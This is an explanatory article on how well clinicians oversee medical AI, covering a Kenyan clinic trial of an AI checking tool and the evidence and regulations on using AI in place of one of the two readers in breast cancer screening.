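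Medical Economics reports that in one of the newest comparisons, OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of the 302 they reviewed. Such tests use unusually difficult cases, and newer models have since replaced o3, which dates from 2025. On cases this difficult, doctors would be as poorly placed to reject the model's answer as primary care doctors were with skin disease.

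Trials closer to practice have looked for over-reliance but have not measured how often doctors catch errors. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested spoken AI support during consultations with simulated patients and reported a signal of over-reliance. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 trial with real patients, a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is good evidence that doctors did not copy the chatbot's output wholesale, but comparing whole sets of notes can't show how a doctor handled a particular wrong statement.

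### The Kenyan clinics: AI checks the clinician

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya, uses a language model to check clinicians' work, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Its clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised internship, see patients and enter their findings and plans in the electronic record. AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o, reviews each entry and shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, or a red pop-up for a serious one. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert but can then ignore it.

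Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared clinicians with and without a tool based on a language model over 39,849 visits. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the visits without knowing which had used AI. They found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, which makes the model, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

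At first, clinicians often ignored the red alerts. Penda then coached them, praised those who used the tool well, and told each clinician how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. This probably explains much of the benefit, but an alert counts as unresolved whether the clinician rightly rejected it or didn't read it. The reviewers found no diagnostic error in 54% of visits that ended with a red alert on the diagnosis.

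The tool also missed errors. The reviewers found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where its final rating of the diagnosis was green. This figure includes visits by clinicians who never saw the ratings, so we can't tell from it whether the green tick made anyone less careful. The reviewers also agreed only moderately often about what counted as an error.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of nearly the same tool, with 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference could have been due to chance. The tool did improve the clinicians' recorded diagnoses and treatment plans. Michigan Public (2026) describes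 one clinical officer who credits it with helping her find a baby's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed.

This trial also counted wrong outputs in routine care. An expert panel judged whether the advice in 1,000 red alerts was correct and whether the clinician had followed it.

| Panel's view of the advice | Alerts | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
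| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 | 180 | 532 | 206 |
| Neutral | 40 | 6 | 25 | 9 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate, somewhat or clearly | 42 | 9 | 16 | 17 |

Clinicians rejected 40% of the bad advice and 22% of the good advice, so they could distinguish the two to some extent. But they followed bad advice in full about as often as good advice (21% and 20%). There were only 42 bad outputs, so the true rejection rate for bad advice could plausibly be from about 27% to 55%. Rejecting the advice also took no effort, because the clinicians had already written a plan. In Biro's study, by contrast, the error went to the patient unless the clinician acted.

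### What happens when errors become rarer

Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o did, which helps patients. But doctors may check these models less, as Romeo and Conti's review suggests, and the remaining errors may be subtler.

Suppose a model makes errors in 10% of its drafts and doctors catch a third of them. About 67 of every 1,000 drafts would then reach patients with an error. If a better model made errors in 8% of its drafts, but doctors checked less carefully and caught only a tenth of them, the number would rise to 72. If the error rate fell to 2%, the number would be at most 20, even if doctors caught nothing. If doctors start out catching a third of errors, a better model is therefore certain to reduce the number that reach patients only if it cuts the error rate by more than a third.

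The doctor's review also becomes less productive. In the first case, a doctor catches one error in every 30 drafts. If 2% of drafts contain an error and the doctor catches a tenth of those errors, the doctor catches one in every 500 drafts, which takes more than eight hours of reading at a minute per draft.

None of these language model studies tested whether doctors catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer, and comparing the studies does not answer that question either.

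| Study | Share of outputs that were wrong | How doctors handled the wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | 50%, planted | Right diagnosis in about 62% of cases |
| *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, model without tools | About 32% | Distrusted about 33% |
| Biro and colleagues | 22% | Corrected about 33% |
| Agweyu and colleagues, red alerts | 4% | Rejected 40% |

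The catch rate does not fall steadily as errors become rarer, but the tasks differ too much to draw a conclusion from this. The closest direct evidence is the skin experiment by Groh and colleagues, in which doctors who had used a more accurate AI were more likely to act on the same suggestion. This result measures how readily doctors accept advice rather than how many errors they catch.

A direct test would randomly assign doctors to drafts with many errors or few, and include the same errors in both sets. It would have to be large, because few drafts in the low-error set would contain a mistake. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a trial of image-reading AI, pathologists made 5,264 AI-assisted readings, and the AI was wrong in 120 of them, or about 2%. At that rate, only about seven of the 360 drafts that Biro's 20 doctors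 read between them would have contained a mistake.

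## How can AI replace one of two readers in breast screening?

Breast screening programmes X-ray women without symptoms and typically find cancer in fewer than one in a hundred. In many European programmes two people read every mammogram, which is called **double reading**, because a single reader misses some cancers. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* found that, for 23% of the cancers one programme detected, one of the two radiologists had scored the mammogram negative. On average, each reader therefore missed about one in nine of the cancers the pair found.

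Two readers also raise more false alarms than one, so programmes add **arbitration**, in which a third reader or a consensus meeting decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Some UK centres arbitrate only when the readers disagree, while others do so whenever either reader wants a recall. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, measured the effect at two London centres. If the centres had recalled every woman either reader flagged, they would have recalled about 870 of every 10,000 women without cancer. Arbitration cut this to about 350, but it also dismissed some real cancers.

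*Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* describes double reading as the European standard and single reading as the norm in the United States. American clinics therefore usually have no second reader to replace. The UK screens about two million women a year, which requires about four million readings, but it has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs.

### Four designs and the reading they need

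Programmes could use AI in four main ways. The workload comparison assumes 10,000 mammograms, of which the AI rates 56.7% as low-risk. That share comes from PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 screening examinations reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Two radiologists still read every mammogram in PRAIM, so the study did not test using fewer readers.

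| Design | Who reads | Human reads before arbitration | Where a human can catch an AI error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading without AI | Two people read everything | 20,000 | |
| AI as second reader | One person reads everything | 10,000 | First reader, then arbitration |
| AI triage | One person reads low-risk mammograms, two read the rest | 14,330 | The single reader, or two readers and arbitration |
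| AI clearance | Nobody reads low-risk mammograms, two people read the rest | 8,660 | Nowhere, for a mammogram the AI clears |
| AI safety net | Two people read everything, with about 90 second looks | About 20,090 | The reader who gets the prompt, then arbitration |

The amount of reading that AI triage saves depends heavily on the threshold for sending a mammogram to two readers. MASAI, a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, sent far fewer mammograms to two readers. Kristina Lång and colleagues reported in 2023 that it cut reading by 44.3%, which would reduce the reads needed for 10,000 mammograms from 20,000 to about 11,100.

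### AI as the second reader

In this design, a human reader and the AI each decide whether to recall the woman, without seeing the other's answer. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration. The human reader cannot rely on the AI's answer, which is an advantage over some human pairs, because UK systems let the second reader see the first reader's opinion.

Replacing the second reader with AI halves the number of initial reads but saves less than half the work, because the AI and the first reader disagree more often than two people do. Warren and colleagues ran a Google system on past mammograms and counted the cases that would have needed arbitration. The number rose from about 390 to 940 per 10,000 mammograms at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and from about 1,130 to 1,380 at the centre that arbitrated every proposed recall.

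They assumed that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single read, and estimated that the AI would save 36% of reading time at the first centre and 44% at the second. Applying that assumption directly to their published counts gives a saving of only about a third at each centre. Two people would still have to read the mammograms of the 8.7% of women the AI could not handle, such as those with implants.

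### Do arbitrators accept what only the AI has found?

An AI second reader can increase cancer detection only if arbitrators accept its findings. To test whether they do, Warren and colleagues had 22 experienced readers work in pairs on 8,732 arbitrations, some with two human opinions and some with one human and one AI opinion. The AI drew boxes around suspicious areas but gave no score. The mammograms were several years old, so the researchers knew which women had later developed cancer.

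The overall result was a draw. With the AI, the process detected 49.2% of cancers and cleared 96.8% of women without cancer, compared with 48.0% and 96.5% for two human readers. The detection rates look low because the study counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including those the original screening had missed. The missed cancers are where an AI could help most:

| Cancers the original screening missed | Two humans: flagged before arbitration | Still flagged after | Human and AI: flagged before arbitration | Still flagged after |
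|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

Before arbitration, adding the AI more than doubled the share of these cancers that a human reader or the AI had flagged, but arbitration removed nearly all of that gain.

Based on the published figures, the AI flagged an estimated 105 of the cancers that double reading had missed, and the arbitrators overruled 80 of those flags, or roughly 76%. They also overruled 73.8% of its flags on women without cancer, so they rejected correct flags on these missed cancers about as often as false ones.

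The arbitrators wrongly overruled the AI 93 times, including on 13 cancers that the original screening had found, but some of these decisions were reasonable. The researchers knew the cancer's location in 84 of these cases. In 36 of those, the AI had marked the wrong place, so the arbitrators were right to see nothing there. In 44, the AI had put a box on the cancer (24 of them with no other boxes) and the pair still dismissed it, though some of those cancers may have looked harmless at the time.

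Warren and colleagues suggest several reasons for the dismissals. The AI did not compare the mammogram with the woman's earlier ones, and an area that has not changed for three years reassures a reader. The overruled cases also had more than twice as many misplaced boxes as cancer cases in general, which may have made the correct box less convincing. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before, so more practice might help.

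Human arbitrators also dismiss cancers that people have flagged. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* found that, in a Swiss programme, radiologists had flagged a finding and discussed it at a consensus meeting for 26.1% of women who later had an interval cancer. They ordered further tests for about half of these women, but the tests did not find the cancer.

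Earlier studies simulated the arbitrators instead of asking real ones. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma et al., 2023) combined the AI with the original first reader on 275,900 mammograms from the UK and Hungary. When the two disagreed, the simulation used the original arbitration decision, or the original second reader's opinion if there had been no arbitration. In the simulation, arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3% of cases, while the total human workload fell by 30% to 45%.

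The most important question is what happens when the AI flags a woman whom both original readers cleared, but the simulation assumed that she would always be cleared. It therefore could not show the AI finding a cancer that both readers had missed or causing a false alarm that neither had raised. Such simulations are useful for estimating workload but provide little evidence about extra detection.

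AI could instead help to decide arbitrated cases. *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* applied an AI score to 2,257 women whom a programme had recalled in 2011–2013. Dropping the lowest-scoring findings would have prevented 30.1% of false-positive recalls, but sensitivity would have fallen from 96.7% to 91.1%, or about 17 more missed cancers out of 305. Warren and colleagues mention the opposite approach of recalling a woman without arbitration when the AI is very confident. This would stop arbitrators from dismissing cancers that the AI detected with high confidence, but it would also stop them from correcting its most confident false positives.

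### AI triage

In a triage design, the AI scores each mammogram first, then one person reads the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones. The MASAI trial used this design, and its AI also highlighted suspicious areas for the readers, according to The Independent's *AI-supported breast cancer screenings result in fewer aggressive cases*.

The obvious weakness is that the single reader knows the AI has rated the mammogram low-risk and that nobody else will look at it. In the staged experiment described earlier, radiologists usually chose the wrong category when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

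The reader's job is also harder because cancers are rare among mammograms that the AI tags as normal. In PRAIM, two radiologists found 45 cancers among 262,055 such mammograms, or one in about 5,800. Readers in the German programme normally have to read mammograms from at least 5,000 women a year. Someone who read only AI-normal mammograms at that rate could go a year without seeing a cancer.

PRAIM also gives a hint about whether AI support makes readers less careful. Among mammograms that the AI classified as normal, readers found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 with AI support and 2.3 without it. But both groups sent about 5% of these mammograms to a consensus meeting, which doesn't suggest that the AI's tag made readers less willing to raise a concern. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups of women may have differed, and with only 45 cancers the gap could be due to chance.

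A lower threshold for double reading gives more women the protection of a second reader but saves less work. At MASAI's threshold, roughly one mammogram in nine had two readers, so more of the cancers depended on a single reader than they would at PRAIM's. The trial's interval cancer rate was still no higher than with double reading, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026).

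### AI clearance

Letting AI clear the lowest-risk mammograms without a radiologist would save the most reading. If PRAIM's sites had done this for every mammogram the AI tagged as normal, they would have missed the 45 cancers that radiologists found in that group. That is about one for every 10,000 women screened, compared with the roughly 60 per 10,000 that the programme finds. A stricter threshold would miss fewer cancers but save less work.

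Here people oversee the system as a whole by choosing the threshold and checking samples, much as a hospital might with software that reports normal chest X-rays. Sampling would be a weak check, because double reading 10,000 mammograms the AI had cleared would turn up only about two cancers. If the AI got worse and the number doubled to four, nobody could distinguish the increase from chance.

The AI can get worse without anyone changing it. Warren and colleagues cite research in which an X-ray manufacturer's software upgrade altered an AI's performance. In their own study, the process with the AI detected 5.7 percentage points fewer of the cancers on Siemens machines than two human readers did, though that group had only 35 cancers. Siemens makes about 16% of the machines in the UK programme, but its images made up only 0.9% of the AI's training data. Someone who reads every mammogram may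 notice such a failure, but if the AI clears some mammograms without a human reader, the first sign could be a woman finding a lump.

### AI as a safety net

When AI is used as a safety net, two people still read each mammogram. If a reader marks one as normal but the AI rates it as highly suspicious, the software prompts the reader to look again and highlights the suspicious area. This saves no reading, although a programme could combine it with triage.

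In PRAIM, readers with AI support saw such a prompt for 2,233 of 260,739 examinations and accepted 1,077 of the prompts. These led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about one cancer for every five accepted prompts. The other reader might have caught some of the 204 cancers anyway.

The safety net fails when the reader dismisses a correct prompt. Readers rejected just over half of the prompts they saw, and the published counts do not include how many of those women had cancer. Readers might also look less carefully at first if they expect a prompt whenever they miss something. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a German study of a related approach, in which AI read independently alongside the usual two readers.

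### Laws that require human readers

In Germany, the environment ministry's breast screening ordinance, the *Brustkrebs-Früherkennungs-Verordnung* (2018), requires two qualified persons to read each mammogram independently. If either finds something that needs further tests, both must assess it together with at least one more qualified reader. The ordinance permits screening X-rays only if the programme meets these conditions, so the X-ray itself would be unlawful if AI replaced one of the two readers.

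The G-BA, the committee that decides what German statutory health insurance covers, also sets rules for screening. Its *Krebsfrüherkennungs-Richtlinie* (2009), in the version in force since September 2025, requires two doctors to read the mammograms without knowing each other's findings. If they disagree, they must settle the case in a consensus conference with the doctor in charge of the screening unit.

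Using AI for triage, for clearance or as a second reader would require changes to both texts, but using it as a safety net would not, because two doctors still read every mammogram. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *How's AI working in breast cancer screening in Europe*, the Aachen radiologist Christiane Kuhl says that AI is "not accepted to replace radiologist reading" in the German programme. Alexander Katalinic, one of the PRAIM researchers, told Inside Precision Medicine that AI could probably replace at least one of the two readers, though perhaps only for mammograms it tags as normal.

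Lawmakers would have to do more than replace the word "persons" in the ordinance. It defines a qualified reader partly by how many women's mammograms they read each year, which doesn't show whether software reads them well. German readers also have to assess a standard collection of test cases, in principle every year, and can lose their authorisation if they repeatedly do badly. Lawmakers could require an AI to pass a similar test after every update. They would also have to decide how the consensus conference should handle the AI's findings, because the AI in the London study marked them only with a box, whereas a doctor can explain why they flagged a shadow.

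A change to the two-reader rule would probably go through the federal radiation protection office (BfS). The ministry raised the programme's upper age limit to 75 after the BfS had reviewed the evidence. In August 2025 the G-BA (2025) noted that such a review could also cover how doctors read the images. According to the G-BA (2025), a draft amendment that November dealt with screening from age 45 and remote supervision of the staff who take the X-rays, but did not change the two-reader rule.

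The United States requires one reader per mammogram, and the Mammography Quality Standards Act requires that reader to be a qualified physician. FDA regulations require the report to name the physician. A clinic can already add AI as a second reader or a safety net. Clearing AI to replace the physician would conflict with the Act, so Congress would have to amend it.

In the UK, double reading is based largely on screening programme guidance, which leaves each service to set its own reading policy. The programme could therefore probably replace one reader with AI without new legislation.

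## What have breast screening trials found, and what have programmes decided?

Most studies of AI in breast screening use old mammograms, so the AI's results did not affect any woman's care. The main exceptions are two Swedish studies, a German one and data from a Danish programme. Of these, only Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI.

### How MASAI worked

Researchers at Lund University enrolled women at four screening sites in south-west Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. They randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. Only 172 women declined to take part, so the participants closely resemble the women who normally attend screening.

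In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but the researchers asked them to read the images before turning on the marks. The researchers also asked radiologists to recall every woman in the highest-scoring 1%, except for obvious false alarms.

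Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, explain that they wanted the AI's risk score to influence the radiologists. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew a mammogram was low-risk, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high-risk. The trial therefore tested readers who partly relied on the AI, not readers who checked it independently.

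### Fewer readings and more cancers found

The 2023 paper was a safety check on the first 80,033 women. The researchers could have stopped the trial if detection in the AI group had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, but it was 6.1, compared with 5.1 in the control group. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported detection for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) added two years of follow-up.

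| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with almost the same number of false alarms. This is strong evidence that doing fewer readings did not reduce detection.

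The time saved is less certain because the researchers counted readings but did not time them. Most of the avoided readings were second readings of mammograms that the AI rated as lower risk, which are probably quick to read. In the German PRAIM study, radiologists with AI support spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms that the AI tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those it left unclassified. Radiologists' time in MASAI therefore probably fell by less than 44%.

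### What the interval cancers show

Interval cancers were the trial's main outcome because they include the cancers that screening missed. They also tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. The AI group had 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, or about one fewer for every 4,800 screened.

That difference could easily be due to chance. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the true effect could plausibly be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. In absolute terms, that range runs from about one interval cancer prevented for every 1,600 women screened to one added for every 3,200.

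MASAI was a **non-inferiority** trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The researchers set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, taking into account the reading work that AI would save. The upper limit of 18% is within that margin, so AI-supported reading passed, but it would have failed with a margin of 15%.

Some reports went further. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) says AI reduced cancer diagnoses in the years after screening by 12%. A trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group, about eleven times as many as MASAI had, for an 80% chance of confirming a reduction that small.

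The same caution applies to the more aggressive interval cancers. The AI group had 43 of the faster-growing subtypes, 27% fewer than the control group's 59. A simple calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 51% fewer to 8% more. Gommers and her co-authors presented these counts as descriptive and did not claim to have proved a difference.

### Did the radiologists rely too much on the AI?

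Lång and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the AI did not seem to cause harmful automation bias, because the false-positive rate had not risen. That rate only reflects errors of commission. An error of omission, such as missing a cancer because the AI rated the mammogram low-risk, would show up later as an interval cancer.

The 2026 result is reassuring about omissions because interval cancers rose little, if at all. But it combines two groups, so radiologists could have missed more cancers among the mammograms they read alone and made up for it by finding more among those that scored 10. There were few cancers to miss in the first group. At the safety check, radiologists had found only six among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, or about one in 5,000.

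Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* (the headline gets the interval cancer result backwards) that the Lund team will run the software on the control group's mammograms. The team could then compare how radiologists read low-risk mammograms with and without AI, which is the most direct test of omission errors available from the trial.

The radiologists recalled only 39% of the women the software flagged as the highest-scoring 1%, although they had been instructed to recall all but the obvious false alarms. At the safety check, 72% of the women recalled from this group had cancer. Whether the radiologists were right not to recall the rest depends on how many of those women later developed cancer. The Lund team is now checking which interval cancers were visible on the original images.

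The gain in detection grew from 20% at the safety check to 29% at the end. Hernström and colleagues suggest that this happened because radiologists got used to the AI and trusted it more, but chance could also explain it. More trust is not necessarily better. Lång and colleagues warned that good trial results could lead radiologists to over-rely on AI, which a 20-month trial might not reveal.

### ScreenTrustCAD: AI in place of one reader

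MASAI had a radiologist read every mammogram and used AI to decide which ones needed a second radiologist. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) tested AI as an independent reader at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm. Two radiologists and an AI system from Lunit each read mammograms from 55,581 women without seeing one another's results. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists who could see the AI's results discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman.

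Because all three read every mammogram, the researchers could work out what would have happened with fewer readers.

| Who reads first | Sent to discussion | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

One radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. Replacing one radiologist with AI halves the first readings but adds discussions. If a discussion takes five times as long as a reading, as Warren and colleagues assumed in London, the total work falls by about 39%.

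The table also shows that the discussion meetings recalled 87 of the 1,898 women whose mammograms only the AI had flagged, fewer than one in 20. Of those 87 women, 19 had cancer. When at least one radiologist had flagged the mammogram, the meetings recalled about 40% of the women. Dembrower and colleagues think that radiologists leaned towards clearing a woman when they knew that two colleagues had already cleared her.

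*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, a later paper by the same group, reports that recalled women were more likely to have cancer if the AI had flagged them than if a radiologist had. This doesn't prove that the AI's flags were better, since those at the meetings may have recalled only the women with the most convincing AI flags. The missing figure is how many of the roughly 1,800 women flagged only by the AI and cleared at the meetings later had cancer. The researchers planned to follow up such cases.

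All the women had the same three readers, so the study could not compare interval cancers between methods. The radiologists also knew that a colleague was reading the same mammogram, so the study could not show whether a radiologist without a human partner would become more or less careful. Lunit reimbursed the hospital's costs.

### PRAIM: when radiologists choose whether to use AI

The German PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, covered 12 sites and was more than four times the size of MASAI. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could choose case by case whether to use software from the company Vara. The researchers counted a mammogram as AI-supported if at least one radiologist had used the software, and in 59% of AI-supported mammograms only one had.

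This choice made the two groups hard to compare because radiologists could see the AI's "normal" tag in the list of mammograms waiting for a reader. Some used Vara's viewer for the mammograms tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the others. They did so partly because the usual software had a useful zoom function that Vara's viewer lacked for part of the study, and partly because consensus meetings ran more smoothly when everyone had used the same program.

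As a result, the AI group had a higher proportion of women who were unlikely to have cancer. The AI had tagged 59.4% of mammograms in that group as normal, compared with 53.3% in the control group. A simple comparison of the two groups would therefore make AI look worse than it was.

The researchers learned of the habit while they were still collecting data and changed their analysis plan. They estimated each mammogram's chance of being in the AI group, based on the team of readers and the AI's tag, and gave the most weight to mammograms with a similar chance of being in either group.

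| Cancers found per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple count | 6.4 | 6.0 | about 8% |
| After adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 | 17.6% |

More than half of the reported gain therefore comes from the adjustment. The method is reasonable and the direction of the correction makes sense, but it can only correct for what the researchers recorded. If radiologists also turned to the AI when something on an image worried them, the AI group would contain extra cancers that the adjustment did not remove, and the study would overstate the gain. If they moved difficult images to their usual software, the study would understate it.

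The researchers tested for leftover bias with a made-up intervention that should have had no effect. The estimated difference was 0.8%, but the confidence interval ran from about −10% to +12%, so a moderate bias could have gone unnoticed. Vara staff co-wrote the paper. PRAIM is good evidence that radiologists in ordinary clinics can use AI without recalling more women, and weaker evidence about how many more cancers they find with it.

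### Results from Denmark

The Capital Region of Denmark, which includes Copenhagen, added AI to its screening programme in November 2021. One radiologist read the mammograms that the AI rated low-risk, and two read the others with its help. In *Radiology* in 2024, Andreas Lauritzen and colleagues compared 58,246 women screened in the first year with 60,751 screened in the year before. Detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women, recalls fell from 3.1% to 2.5%, and the reading workload fell by about a third.

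Anything else that changed between the two years, such as the staff or the women who attended, could have contributed. False alarms fell by about a third in Denmark but did not change in MASAI. One likely reason is that the Danish programme started with a higher rate, 2.4% of women compared with 1.4% in MASAI's control group. The agreement on detection and workload still suggests that MASAI's results were not peculiar to one group of radiologists in Malmö.

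### EDITH and other trials

In February 2025 the UK government announced EDITH, a trial of AI in the NHS breast screening programme involving nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites. It is meant to find out whether one specialist with AI can safely do work that now takes two.

The UK needs its own trial partly because it invites women every three years, while the Swedish programme invites them every 18 months to two years. A cancer missed at a UK screening has longer to grow before the next mammogram, so any harm from missed cancers could be greater than in MASAI.

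The NHS evidence so far is mixed. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from five NHS services. The AI detected 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. In a simulation where it replaced the second reader, detection rose by 17.7% and reading time fell by 32%. But nearly all the extra detection disappeared when Warren and colleagues had real readers arbitrate between a Google system and a human reader. The EDITH trial will be more informative than either study if it reports what arbitrators do with cancers that only the AI has flagged.

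Other randomised trials are under way in Norway and Australia, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*. In the United States, the PRISM trial compares radiologists with and without AI support. There is no second reading for AI to replace there, so any benefit has to come from finding more cancers or reducing false alarms.

### Overdiagnosis

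**Overdiagnosis** means finding a cancer that would never have harmed the woman. She then has surgery, radiotherapy or drugs she did not need. Overdiagnosis is hard to measure because nobody can tell which individual cancers would have stayed harmless.

The MASAI results are a reason to take overdiagnosis seriously. With AI, radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. The other 65 might be cancers that would otherwise have been found at the next screening or later. Some might never have caused symptoms, and part of the gap might be chance. The same uncertainty affects the higher sensitivity, since overdiagnosed cancers count as correct detections.

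The types of extra cancer are partly reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, meaning they had spread into surrounding breast tissue, and 23 were in situ, meaning they were still confined to where they started. Low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to stay harmless, did not increase. However, 33 of the 53 invasive cancers were grade I, a type that usually grows slowly.

The balance was less favourable in PRAIM, where more than half of the extra cancers were in situ. After adjustment, radiologists using AI found 1.4 in situ cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 0.8 without it. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could have been due to chance.

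The Lund team plans to study the next screening round, which should help to settle the question. If AI finds dangerous cancers earlier, the AI group should have fewer cancers than the control group in that round, especially large ones. If it has just as many, overdiagnosis becomes a more likely explanation.

### Deaths, other products and updates

No trial has shown that AI-supported screening reduces deaths from breast cancer. Showing this would take many more women and perhaps a decade or more of follow-up, by which time the software would be long out of date. Finding more cancers does not by itself show that fewer women will die. Lång and colleagues point out that tomosynthesis, a type of 3D mammography, also detects more cancers, but that researchers have not convincingly shown that it reduces interval cancers.

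MASAI also tested only one AI product, on one manufacturer's machines, with radiologists from one unit. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. A programme with less experienced radiologists could get worse results, because only one of them would read most mammograms.

Other products have given different results. *Artificial intelligence (AI) for breast cancer screening*, a study of Australian screening data, found that replacing one radiologist with AI cut reading by 41.4% but slightly lowered cancer detection. The AI flagged some interval cancers that the radiologists missed, but the researchers could not tell whether radiologists would have acted on those flags.

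Local conditions can also make the AI's threshold unsuitable. When researchers ran Google's system at 12 NHS sites without letting it affect care, they had to recalibrate the system because the data differed too much from the earlier data. Capio Sankt Göran excluded women with breast implants because nobody had validated its software for them.

Hospitals may no longer be able to buy the version of an AI tool that researchers tested. The MASAI trial used Transpara 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, so a programme like MASAI's would send more of them to two readers. Both versions gave the top score to about the same share of interval cancers (44.5% for the newer version and 45.0%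 for the older one).

This update looks like an improvement, but the next might not be. The MASAI researchers plan to keep their mammograms and run new versions of the AI on them. This will catch a version that scores cancers badly but, unlike the trial, cannot show how radiologists respond to the scores.

### What screening authorities have decided

In Sweden, regional governments run health care and have been the first to introduce AI. Capio Sankt Göran has replaced one of its two readers with AI, after its radiologists had been working evenings and weekends to clear a backlog, according to Healthcare in Europe's *One AI, one radiologist*. In Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, Lång says that many other regions have started to introduce AI. The case for introducing it is stronger in Sweden than anywhere else because the trials took place in its own programme. But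 MASAI's results support using AI for triage, with its score visible to the radiologist. A hospital that replaces one reader is relying on ScreenTrustCAD, which has no comparison of interval cancers.

Denmark's Capital Region started using AI in breast screening in 2021, before any randomised trial had reported. ScienceBlog says that staff shortages were the main reason in both countries. If a programme has too few radiologists, women wait longer for their results while it waits for better evidence. But because the region started early, it now has no comparable group of women screened without AI over the same period.

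The **UK** has been more cautious. In 2021, a review for the UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers, found too little good evidence to bring AI into the breast screening programme. In the larger studies it covered, 34 of 36 AI systems were less accurate than a single radiologist. Those systems are now old, and the government's next major step was to fund the EDITH trial. Delay has drawbacks in the UK too, because it is short of radiologists, but a national programme could repeat a mistake on a very large scale.

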